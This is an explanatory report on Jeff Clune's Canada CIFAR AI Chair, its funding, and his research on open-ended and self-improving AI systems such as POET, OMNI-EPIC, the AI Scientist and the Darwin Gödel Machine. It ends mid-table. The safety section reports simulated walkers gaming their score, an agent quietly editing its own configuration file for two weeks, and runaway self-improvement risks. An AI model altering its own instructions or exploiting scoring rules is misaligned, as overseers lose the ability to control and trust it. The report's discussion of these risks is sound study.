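# Jeff Clune's Canada CIFAR AI Chair and his research on open-ended, self-improving AI

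## What the chair is, what it pays and what can be credited to it

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He studies how AI systems might keep inventing, learning and improving themselves. He helped build the AI Scientist, which carries out machine learning research and writes it up, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a five-year, renewable research award funded by the Canadian government, at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that is trying to develop self-improving AI. Canada is supporting a researcher who pursues much the same goal at a private company, and it takes some care to work out which research the public money paid for.

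Clune has held university and company jobs at the same time for most of his career. According to his CV, he earned a doctorate from Michigan State University in 2010 and was on the faculty of the University of Wyoming from 2013 to 2019. While at Wyoming, he was also a senior leader at the startup Geometric Intelligence. When Uber bought the startup, he became a founding member of Uber AI Labs, where he worked from 2017 to 2019. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, joined UBC as an associate professor in 2021 and became a full professor there in 2024. From 2023 to 2025 he was a senior research advisor at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

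### The award and its dates

The federal government funds the chairs through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which it began in 2017. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, administers them. Each chairholder is a university professor who also belongs to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or Vector in Toronto. CIFAR says the goal is to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and retain those already there, with long-term money for their research and for training students. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors ahead of strategy*, adds that the awards help institutes and universities pay for faculty and their labs. Unlike an ordinary project grant, the chair thus supports a researcher at a Canadian institution rather than a particular study.

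CIFAR's profile page, *Jeff Clune*, gives 2021 as the year he was appointed to the chair, while his CV gives 2022. The public announcements fit the CV. In June 2022, Gormely (2022) introduced him in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems* as one of the Vector Institute's newest faculty members, without mentioning a chair. Sandusky (2022) announced him as a chairholder in *CIFAR, Amii and the Vector Institute name eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* on October 27, 2022.

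CIFAR probably approved the award some time before announcing it, but this is a guess. The renewal supports it slightly, because a five-year term that began in 2021 would end in 2026, when CIFAR renewed him. But CIFAR was committing the last of its money that spring and may have renewed some people early. The year matters because Clune arrived at UBC in 2021. If the chair was already on offer then, it may have helped bring him to Canada, but if it came in 2022, it can only have helped keep him there.

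CIFAR and the Canadian government announced the renewal of Clune's chair on May 21, 2026, at an AI conference in Alberta. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists him as one of three renewed chairs at Vector. The round covered 42 people and brought the number of chairs to 143.

### The money

Clune does not disclose what he receives. His CV has an entry for the 2022 award and another for the 2026 renewal, and he describes each as a "substantial, but confidential amount." (Sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

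The public figure is $24 million for all 42 chairs in the 2026 round, an average of about $571,000 per chair, or $114,000 a year over five years. This average is not a reliable estimate of Clune's award, because it mixes new appointments with renewals and CIFAR's announcement does not indicate that everyone gets the same amount. (CIFAR's list names 22 new chairs and 20 renewed ones; BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reverses the two numbers.) Clune's own entries also combine the chair with his Vector faculty membership, so even the confidential amount may not be for the chair alone. The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine date from before the renewal, so any chair money behind them came from the 2022 award, and CIFAR announced that round without a total.

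Hemmadi reports that the $24 million was the last of $162.2 million that CIFAR administers for the program. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a page on the federal industry department's website, gives a higher figure of $208 million that CIFAR is to receive over the ten years from 2021–22 to 2030–31. That sum also covers CIFAR's other research and training programs, which probably accounts for the difference. The 2017 budget had earlier provided $125 million, which started the chairs and supported the three institutes.

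### How long it lasts, and the 2026 strategy

Clune's renewed term should run to 2031, when the program's ten-year funding cycle ends. In May 2026, some other chairs had funding secured for a shorter period. Elissa Strome, director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that all current positions were funded until at least March 2027, and that CIFAR could renew them without a gap if the government extended the program during that fiscal year. CIFAR and the three institutes had asked in July 2025 for another $186 million to extend the program to 2036. The government did not immediately agree, and instead promised a broader update of its AI strategy.

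That update came on June 4, 2026, two weeks after Clune's renewal. In the launch announcement, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised investments in the chairs but did not give an amount. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) sets a target of growing "from 130 to nearly 200 researchers."

The government's starting number of 130 chairs is odd, since CIFAR had just counted 143. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* describes an expansion from 143 to nearly 200, which would add fewer than 60 chairs. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports roughly 70 more appointments, which matches the government's number. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomes the plan to reach nearly 200 but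 does not resolve the discrepancy. The plan changes little for Clune before 2031. It makes the program look likely to outlast his current term, though a target for the number of chairs does not guarantee funding to renew them.

The strategy also puts $130 million into commercializing research at the three institutes, including support for researchers who found startups. The government wants the institutes to turn more of their discoveries into Canadian companies and complains that too many promising companies grow outside Canada. So a chairholder who starts a company does not appear to be misusing the program, and the commitment on chairs sets no conditions on what the company builds.

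### Whether this is AI safety funding

CIFAR's overview of the field, *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, lists safety as one of many topics for the chairs, alongside drug discovery, autonomous systems and materials, so the chair is not strictly AI safety funding. Some chairholders do work on safety, including David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, whose chair CIFAR renewed in the same round as Clune's.

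CIFAR runs a safety program separate from the chairs. The Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program at CIFAR supports research on the risks of advanced AI, including malicious use and unintended harm. The federal industry department leads it and CIFAR administers it. The 2026 strategy also treats the two separately, with $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in the chapter on protecting Canadians and the chairs in the chapter on building up the country's own AI capacity. Some chairholders also have roles in the safety program. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, for example, direct it. CIFAR's directory lists their roles in the program but none for Clune.

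Sandusky's 2022 announcement of the appointment describes Clune as trying to create AI that could improve itself forever by setting and solving its own learning challenges. CIFAR was therefore open about backing research on self-improving AI, and it did not present Clune as a safety researcher. His current Vector Institute faculty profile, *Jeff Clune*, lists AI safety among his interests, in particular recommendations for regulation and making agents easier to interpret, but this is evidence about what he works on and does not make the award a safety grant.

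One grant among Clune's other support since he came to Canada has safety as its stated purpose. The table lists the CV entries for this support, except for two private gifts of $13,000 and $16,000.

| Year | Source | Amount | Purpose stated in the CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Canada CIFAR AI Chair and Vector faculty membership | Confidential | None |
| 2022 | NSERC, the federal science and engineering research council (Discovery Grant) | $205,000 | None |
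| 2023 | Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization | $672,000 | None |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker | $134,000 | None |
| 2024 | Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit | $423,101 | Computing resources for AI safety research |
| 2024 | Killam Accelerator Research Fellowship | $110,000 | A year's release from teaching, and research funding |
| 2025 | Apple | $55,000 | Research grant, no topic |
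| 2026 | Renewal of the chair and Vector membership | Confidential | None |

The CV lists only a name and a sum for the Open Philanthropy grant, so it doesn't show whether the money was for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy has funded a great deal of that research, but a funder's general interests are weak evidence about one grant.

### What can be credited to the chair

Research counts as "chair-funded" here only if its authors name the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program as a funding source, which they would normally do in a paper's acknowledgements. It is not enough that Clune held the chair when the paper came out, or that the title appears beside his name. Even an acknowledgement shows only that some of the money went into the work, not how much or whether the authors would have done the same research without it.

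The five works that matter most for Clune's research on self-improving AI are the AI Scientist; the Darwin Gödel Machine; OMNI-EPIC, which generates new training tasks as code; Automated Design of Agentic Systems, in which a model searches for better agent designs; and Hyperagents, a 2026 follow-up on self-improvement. Clune and his co-authors published all five between 2024 and 2026, after his time at OpenAI and while he held the chair. The chair could therefore have funded any of them, but Clune's CV and CIFAR's announcements don't establish that it did. The CV doesn't match grants to papers, and the announcements of his appointment and renewal mention none of the five.

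Any chair money would have been only part of Clune's funding. The grants and gifts with published amounts since 2021 add up to about $1.63 million, some of it in computing time and teaching release. As a rough guide to scale, if the 2022 award was as large as the 2026 average, the chair would have supplied about a quarter of the total. Clune's students also brought funding. Shengran Hu, first author of the Automated Design of Agentic Systems paper and joint first author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, received a $72,800 fellowship from UBC's computer science department in 2023. The AI Scientist had a corporate partner, the Japanese company Sakana AI, and Clune and his co-authors presented the work on the company's blog.

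Clune's work for companies belongs in a different category. At OpenAI he worked on Video PreTraining, a method for learning to play Minecraft from unlabeled online videos. At DeepMind he contributed to Genie, which generates interactive environments, and to SIMA, an agent that acts in 3D virtual worlds. The DeepMind projects fall within the years of his chair, so one cannot separate the two kinds of work by a paper's date.

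CIFAR's web pages don't clearly separate work done under the chair from Clune's other research. Its profile of him lists seven "relevant publications," and only two of them, *Thought Cloning* and *OMNI*, are university research from his time as a chairholder. The other five are *Video PreTraining*, three papers from between 2015 and 2019, and a 2021 paper on Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm that, as Gormely notes, he and his colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs. The list is a reasonable summary of his career, but anyone who read it as the output of the chair would credit Canada with work that Uber and OpenAI paid for.

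Like Clune, several other chairholders also have company roles. CIFAR's directory shows Roger Grosse with Anthropic, Sanja Fidler with Nvidia and Joelle Pineau with Cohere. Allowing this may help the program compete, since Canada can hardly match Silicon Valley's pay and a chair lets a researcher keep a position at a Canadian university. The program aims to recruit and retain researchers, and by that standard Clune's record looks good. He has been at UBC since 2021, and CIFAR renewed his chair four months after he co-founded Recursive. It is unknown whether he would have stayed without the award.

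## Open-endedness and AI-generating algorithms

Clune's aim of building AI that keeps setting and solving its own challenges comes from research on open-endedness. An open-ended algorithm is a search process meant to keep producing new and interesting results without a fixed final goal. In most machine learning, by contrast, a researcher chooses a problem, such as recognizing objects in photographs, and an algorithm improves until it solves the problem or gets stuck.

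Clune's standard examples of open-ended processes are biological evolution and human culture, including science and technology. In evolution, new organisms create opportunities for others. Gazelles made cheetahs possible, and trees made vines and canopy butterflies possible. This process produced human intelligence without aiming for it. Technology can also advance indirectly. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. A funder who paid only for faster ways to heat food would have missed it. Researchers call intermediate results such as radar "stepping stones."

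### A stricter definition

"New and interesting" leaves a lot to taste. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a more exact definition: a system is open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The observer can be a person or a program, and tries to predict later outputs from earlier ones. Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the output at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The definition then has two conditions:

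- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T). An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E(t′, T) < E(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes a given later output easier to predict.

Television static fails the novelty condition, even though no two frames are the same. Once an observer learns that the dots are uniformly random, the frames stop getting harder to predict, although nobody can predict a particular dot. If someone keeps switching the television to a different, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch is surprising, but knowing the earlier kinds doesn't help in predicting the next one, so the television fails the learnability condition.

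AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, meets this definition because during training it kept producing strategies that human experts found surprising and could learn from. AlphaGo had a fixed goal, winning at Go, so the definition is looser about goals than the usual description of open-endedness. Foundation models, such as large language models, are trained on broad data. They don't qualify if that data is fixed, because an observer who has fully modeled it has nothing new to discover.

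No finite experiment can show that a system will stay novel forever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time limit. They put the limit at about a month of training for AdA, a DeepMind system that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. After that, its novelty began to level off.

### Keeping an archive: MAP-Elites

Nobody knows in advance which stepping stones will prove useful, so an open-ended algorithm usually keeps many of them in an archive, a stored collection of earlier solutions from which it starts its next attempts. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple way to do this. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is a quality-diversity algorithm, which means that it keeps the best solution found of each of many different kinds instead of one overall winner. It works as follows:

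1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight.
2. The algorithm divides the possible feature values into cells. One cell might be for tall, light robots.
3. It generates some random designs, tests them and puts each in the matching cell. If two designs belong in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
4. It picks a stored design at random, makes a copy with a random change and tests the copy.
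5. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or holds a worse design, and otherwise discards it. It then returns to step 4.

A new design thus competes only against designs of its own kind. To see why this helps, take an invented robot whose speed depends on the length of its legs:

| Leg length (cm) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (meters per minute) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
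| Cell | Short | Short | Medium | Medium | Long | Long |

Suppose each random change lengthens or shortens the legs by 5 or 10 cm, and the search starts at 15 cm. Plain hill-climbing keeps one design and accepts a change only if it increases speed. From 15 cm it can reach 10, 20 or 25 cm, all of which are slower, so it stays at 15 cm permanently, with a speed of 5.

MAP-Elites starts with the same robot in the "short" cell. It then tries a 20 cm robot, which has a speed of only 4, and stores it because the "medium" cell is empty. Later it changes that robot to 25 cm but discards the result because its speed is 2, lower than the stored robot's 4. Another change takes the 20 cm robot to 30 cm and a speed of 6, and from there the search reaches 35 cm and a speed of 9. Storing the slower 20 cm robot allowed the search to find these faster ones.

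Hill-climbing from several starting points would also find the answer in a problem this small. The archive matters more when there are far too many possible designs to sample. But MAP-Elites isn't fully open-ended, because the user fixes the task and the cells at the start.

### POET: inventing problems along with solutions

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) removed part of that restriction by having the algorithm invent the tasks as well. Clune was a co-senior author of this work at Uber AI Labs. In POET, a simulated two-legged walker has to cross a two-dimensional obstacle course. A few numbers describe each course, including the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of the ground. A separate neural network controls the walker on each course.

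POET starts with a flat course and repeats three operations. It makes new courses by randomly changing ones whose walkers already do well, and keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard, with a preference for unusual ones. It trains each walker on its own course. It also regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

With these transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses that the researchers classed as extremely challenging. In one case, a walker on level ground learned to move in a crouch and stopped improving. POET put a copy on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to level ground, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one after the same amount of training.

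The researchers also trained new walkers from scratch on three of the hard courses POET had already solved. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counted as success. This choice of courses somewhat favors POET. The researchers acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a problem that someone picks in advance.

POET is also limited to environments that its list of numbers can describe. It can't produce a course with doors, a world to swim in or a game of chess. As Hughes and colleagues point out, it will run out of new challenges once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

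### Deciding what is interesting

In a larger space of possible tasks, most tasks are pointless, and POET's check on difficulty doesn't solve this problem. A household robot could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways, each of which might be neither too easy nor too hard. Researchers have tried to write formulas that measure how new or interesting a task is, but algorithms tend to exploit them, for example by producing endless trivial variations that count as new.

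*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a foundation model to judge which tasks are interesting. People write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing should reflect some of their preferences. OMNI gives the model a list of tasks the learner already does well and prompts the model to choose which others would be interesting to learn next.

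Zhang and colleagues, including Clune, tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. They used 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that repeated these with different numbers (such as collecting several pieces of wood), and 1,023 on which the learner always failed. They compared three ways of choosing which tasks to practice. The first picked tasks at random. The second favored tasks on which the learner's success rate was changing, a sign of learning. The third, OMNI, used the same rule but made tasks that the language model GPT-3 labeled boring a thousand times less likely to be chosen. The researchers ran each method ten times and counted a task as learned if the success rate reached 20%.

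| Method | Tasks learned (median) | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress only | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 |

OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks, probably because making advanced tools requires gathering the same materials several times. The result is good evidence that choosing tasks well speeds up learning, but weaker evidence about interestingness, because the researchers decided beforehand which tasks were boring and GPT-3 mostly had to detect repetition. Recognizing the promise of an idea that nobody has written about would be a much harder test.

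*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that the foundation model also creates the tasks. The model proposes a task in words, then writes code for the simulated world, the scoring rule and a check for success. In another query, a model compares the task with similar ones in the archive, and OMNI-EPIC discards the task if it adds nothing interesting. The archive keeps failed tasks as well as successful ones to help the model judge what is too hard. In one case, OMNI-EPIC combined a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments after learners had mastered both.

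In one of five short runs with training, learners completed 16 tasks and failed 6. For a longer run that generated tasks for 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that learners would succeed every time. OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the judgments of interest. The researchers' main measure of progress is less convincing because it relies on a foundation model to decide whether each new task is interesting. A blind spot shared by the models that generate and judge the tasks would not show up in the score.

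OMNI-EPIC's acknowledgements list funding from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program, the Vector Institute, Schmidt Futures, NSERC, the US defense research agency DARPA and others. The paper therefore counts as chair-funded, although the chair's share of the funding is unknown.

### The AI-GA proposal

Clune sees this work as part of a route to general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. In 2019 he contrasted two ways to get there. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together, perhaps hundreds of them. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which itself learns to produce general AI. It has three "pillars":

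- Learning architectures: an algorithm searches for good neural network designs, so that people don't have to draw them up.
- Learning the learning algorithms: an outer training process runs over many tasks and produces a system that is better at learning new ones.
- Generating training environments: an algorithm creates the problems from which the system learns, in a useful order. POET, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC belong here.

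Clune considered the last of these the hardest and least studied. His main argument for the approach comes from the history of computer vision. Researchers spent years designing feature detectors by hand, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features overtook the hand-designed ones. He expects the same to happen to the design of AI itself. He also points out that evolution has already produced general intelligence in this way. In 2019 he thought an AI-GA was somewhat more likely than the manual approach to succeed first, but he was highly uncertain.

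The original plan was for an AI-GA to start more or less from scratch, whereas the later systems OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use knowledge from models trained on human writing. Clune had suggested in 2019 that internet data could speed up the work, so this is hardly a reversal. But it makes evolution a weaker precedent, because evolution worked without such knowledge.

An AI-GA need not be open-ended, since it could stop once it produced a system that passed a chosen test of intelligence. Conversely, an open-ended algorithm that composed new music forever might never produce general AI. An AI-GA also differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving, so that gains can compound. POET's walkers, for example, get better at walking but do not improve POET itself. The two ideas overlap if a system's products start to improve the search itself. The Darwin Gödel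 Machine explores this possibility with coding agents.

Evolution needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms, but Clune argues that researchers don't have to copy all of it. If they can identify the principles that made evolution work, he expects them to need orders of magnitude less computation. He adds that computing power keeps growing and that simple methods able to use it have tended to outperform others. Most of the computation would also go into the outer search. The system it produced could learn quickly, just as people do even though evolution is slow.

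This is a reasonable bet, though the experiments so far can't settle it. Each main POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, even though its world was two-dimensional and had only a handful of obstacle types. Faldor and colleagues kept their training runs short because they lacked the computing resources for longer ones. Clune left open whether enough computing power would become available before the manual approach succeeded.

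### Creativity and control

People value open-ended systems for producing things their makers didn't think of, but this also means the makers can't anticipate everything they need to guard against. Clune acknowledged in 2019 that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process leading to intelligence beyond our own. He thought progress might come in a sudden jump, when someone combined the right ingredients with enough computing power. Simulated worlds built on harsh competition might also favor deception and violence, and the resulting AI might be harder to understand than one people had assembled piece by piece. He judged this path more dangerous than the manual one, but recommended it on balance.

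Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why designers have only indirect control over open-ended search. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might lead to something good, and the search may produce systems with drives of their own. Evolution, for instance, selected for survival and reproduction, but human desires match these only roughly, and humans invented birth control.

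Ecoffet and colleagues think this mismatch can also be good, because much of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on their caring about more than reproduction. Safety researchers usually try to keep an AI's goals close to the ones its designers specified, while an open-ended search may work best if the systems it produces can develop beyond those goals. Nobody knows how to allow the good departures and prevent the bad ones. The paper makes few confident recommendations and mostly proposes experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into several copies and measure how far the copies diverge. Another would test whether MAP-Elites can fill a set of desirable cells without ever finding strong solutions for forbidden ones.

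Even simple systems often surprise researchers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Clune co-wrote, reports that many researchers have seen evolving programs subvert their intentions or expose bugs in their code. In the POET experiments, walkers trained from scratch on hard courses learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. This happened under ordinary training with a fixed score, so such behavior is not limited to open-ended systems. The scoring rule was short and the same for every course, so the researchers could easily see what had gone wrong. Such problems may be harder to spot in OMNI-EPIC, where a model writes a new rule for every task.

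More recent work focuses on what happens to safety checks over time. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a system can pass a test today and later produce something the test didn't cover. They cite a report about OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, which are foundation models with code and tools that let them act over many steps. One agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. OpenClaw isn't fully open-ended, but the case shows how a system can alter the instructions meant to guide it.

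Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition based on novelty and learnability. It supports their point about one-time tests, because an observer who stops learning will find a system's outputs increasingly hard to predict. The definition also gives some reason for optimism, since an overseer who keeps watching should get better at predicting what comes next. This supports the continuous monitoring they recommend, though the overseer might still learn too slowly to prevent harm. Unpredictable output also isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that endlessly invented new music could be very surprising but do little damage.

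They go further and claim that speed, novelty and safety form an unavoidable trade-off, so that improving any two makes the third worse. This is plausible when the amount of checking is fixed, since faster and more novel output needs more checking. But they don't measure the trade-off, and better oversight might ease it. They also accept that open-ended search can help with safety, for example by finding inputs that make other models fail.

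The risk an open-ended system poses depends largely on what it can do. The worst POET could produce was a bad walker or an odd obstacle course. OMNI-EPIC writes code, but its creators confined it to a single physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting it download, install and modify any simulator, or write a new one. This would greatly widen the range of tasks it could invent, but it would also remove one of the simplest safeguards on what its code can do.

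## Systems that carry out and improve AI research

AI that does research differs from AI that improves itself. The AI Scientist writes machine learning papers, but its discoveries don't change how it works. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes no papers and studies only how to make itself better at programming, which it does by rewriting its own code. Both keep an archive of earlier attempts.

### How the AI Scientist works

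*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version as a fully automated way to produce a research paper, at about US$15 each. A second version followed in 2025, and Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described both in the journal Nature, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. In the 2024 version, a person supplies a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system then goes through five steps:

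1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes variations on the ideas in its archive. Each has an experimental plan and the model's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. **Novelty check.** The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work.
3. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the program and runs up to five experiments. If one crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four more attempts.
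4. **Paper.** The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and looks up papers to cite.
5. **Review.** A model writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The 2025 version writes its own code without needing a starting program. It explores many versions of an experiment at once in a branching tree, debugging some of the branches that fail and extending the most promising of those that work. A second model, which can read images, critiques the plots. Producing one paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

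### The peer-review test

In 2025 the researchers submitted three papers written by the newer version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller events with lower standards for acceptance. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and its organizers wanted interesting negative results. They and the conference's leadership had agreed to the experiment, and UBC had given ethics approval. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

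One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The researchers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three regardless of the outcome, because the field had no agreed standards for such papers. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper if it had not been withdrawn. The researchers' own reviewers thought that one of the three was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

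Nobody edited the ideas, code or text, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage and, before submitting a paper, checked that its code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, but among others and at a greater total cost. Still, one in three is not the system's unfiltered success rate, which would probably be lower. People also did a large part of a scientist's job when they checked that the experiments tested what they were supposed to test.

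The researchers also found that the papers improve with newer models and with more experiments per paper. Both findings rely on the automated reviewer, which they say performs on par with people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on 2025 conference submissions, the same as the human figure from a 2021 experiment at another conference. However, its errors were mostly wrong acceptances, while the human errors were mostly wrong rejections. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers sensibly, so the trend may well be real, but this one would accept many weak papers.

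### An independent evaluation

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the 2024 version on a topic they chose, reducing the energy use of recommender systems. They supplied a program and two ideas, and the system added ten more. It classed all 12 as novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, which cited a median of five sources. Four of these papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, even though memory use had gone up.

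The seven papers cost US$6 each in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues found that remarkable, but compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They also gave the system's reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine, including four of the accepted ones, so this earlier reviewer seems to have been too harsh, unlike the later one, which is too lenient. The evaluation used one small dataset and one template, so its failure rates may not hold elsewhere.

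The 2025 version addresses many of the faults they found:

| Fault in the 2024 version | Change in the 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Needs a working program from the user | Writes its own |
| Misses existing work on the same idea | Searches the literature while developing the idea |
| Experiments crash | Debugs failed branches and continues from working ones |
| Results give no measure of uncertainty | Repeats experiments and reports averages and spread |
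| Uses only the dataset in the template | Can download others, and tests on at least two |
| Figures are missing or misplaced | An image-reading model checks figures and captions |

These changes have not eliminated the problems. Lu and colleagues still list undeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune looks forward to communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another. Such communities would be self-improving only if the agents used some of their discoveries to change themselves.

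### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a paper by Clune and two colleagues, came close to self-improving AI. Its "meta agent" writes other agents as code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones, but the meta agent itself does not change.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more radical design in 2003, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine makes a change only after proving that it will increase expected utility, meaning the machine's expected success at its own goal. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems. Even a change as promising as giving a coding agent a search tool could confuse the language model that has to use it.

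Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a foundation model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats this loop:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, and having many children already makes it less likely. Every agent keeps some chance.
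2. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and tests the better agents on more.
5. It stores the child in the archive if the child runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the child.

A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. This mattered because two of the steps that led to the best agent on one benchmark lowered the score.

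The researchers ran the loop 80 times on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tried the best agents under conditions that the search had not used:

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
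| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark is expected after picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat inflated for the same reason. Still, the gains on unfamiliar tasks and with another model show that the search found generally useful improvements, such as a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

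On both benchmarks, the full system beat two versions that each lacked part of the method. In the first, the original agent did all the rewriting, as in Automated Design of Agentic Systems, and scores rose early and then leveled off. The second kept no archive and always modified its latest version, so a single bad change made later progress harder. The first comparison matters more for self-improvement because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

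### What is the "self"?

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the Python code around its foundation model, including the instructions, tools and working procedures, but did not change the model itself. In the Polyglot runs, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite the code and OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the test problems. Self-improvement therefore meant improving code that can work with various models, not making a model more intelligent.

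This still counts as recursive self-improvement in a limited sense, since the code rewrites itself. But the model limits how far the process can go. Zhang and colleagues would like a future version to retrain the model, which they left out because it would require more computing and add complexity. People also designed the rules for choosing parents, the benchmarks and the step that turns test results into a proposal for the next feature, and the system couldn't change any of these.

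Some later work improves the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the productivity of whole family lines of agents to guide its search.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let the system rewrite the step that proposes improvements. The original method assumes that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. This is reasonable for coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own code as a result. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements, and it can edit both.

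The researchers tested this on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and on designing the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen:

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
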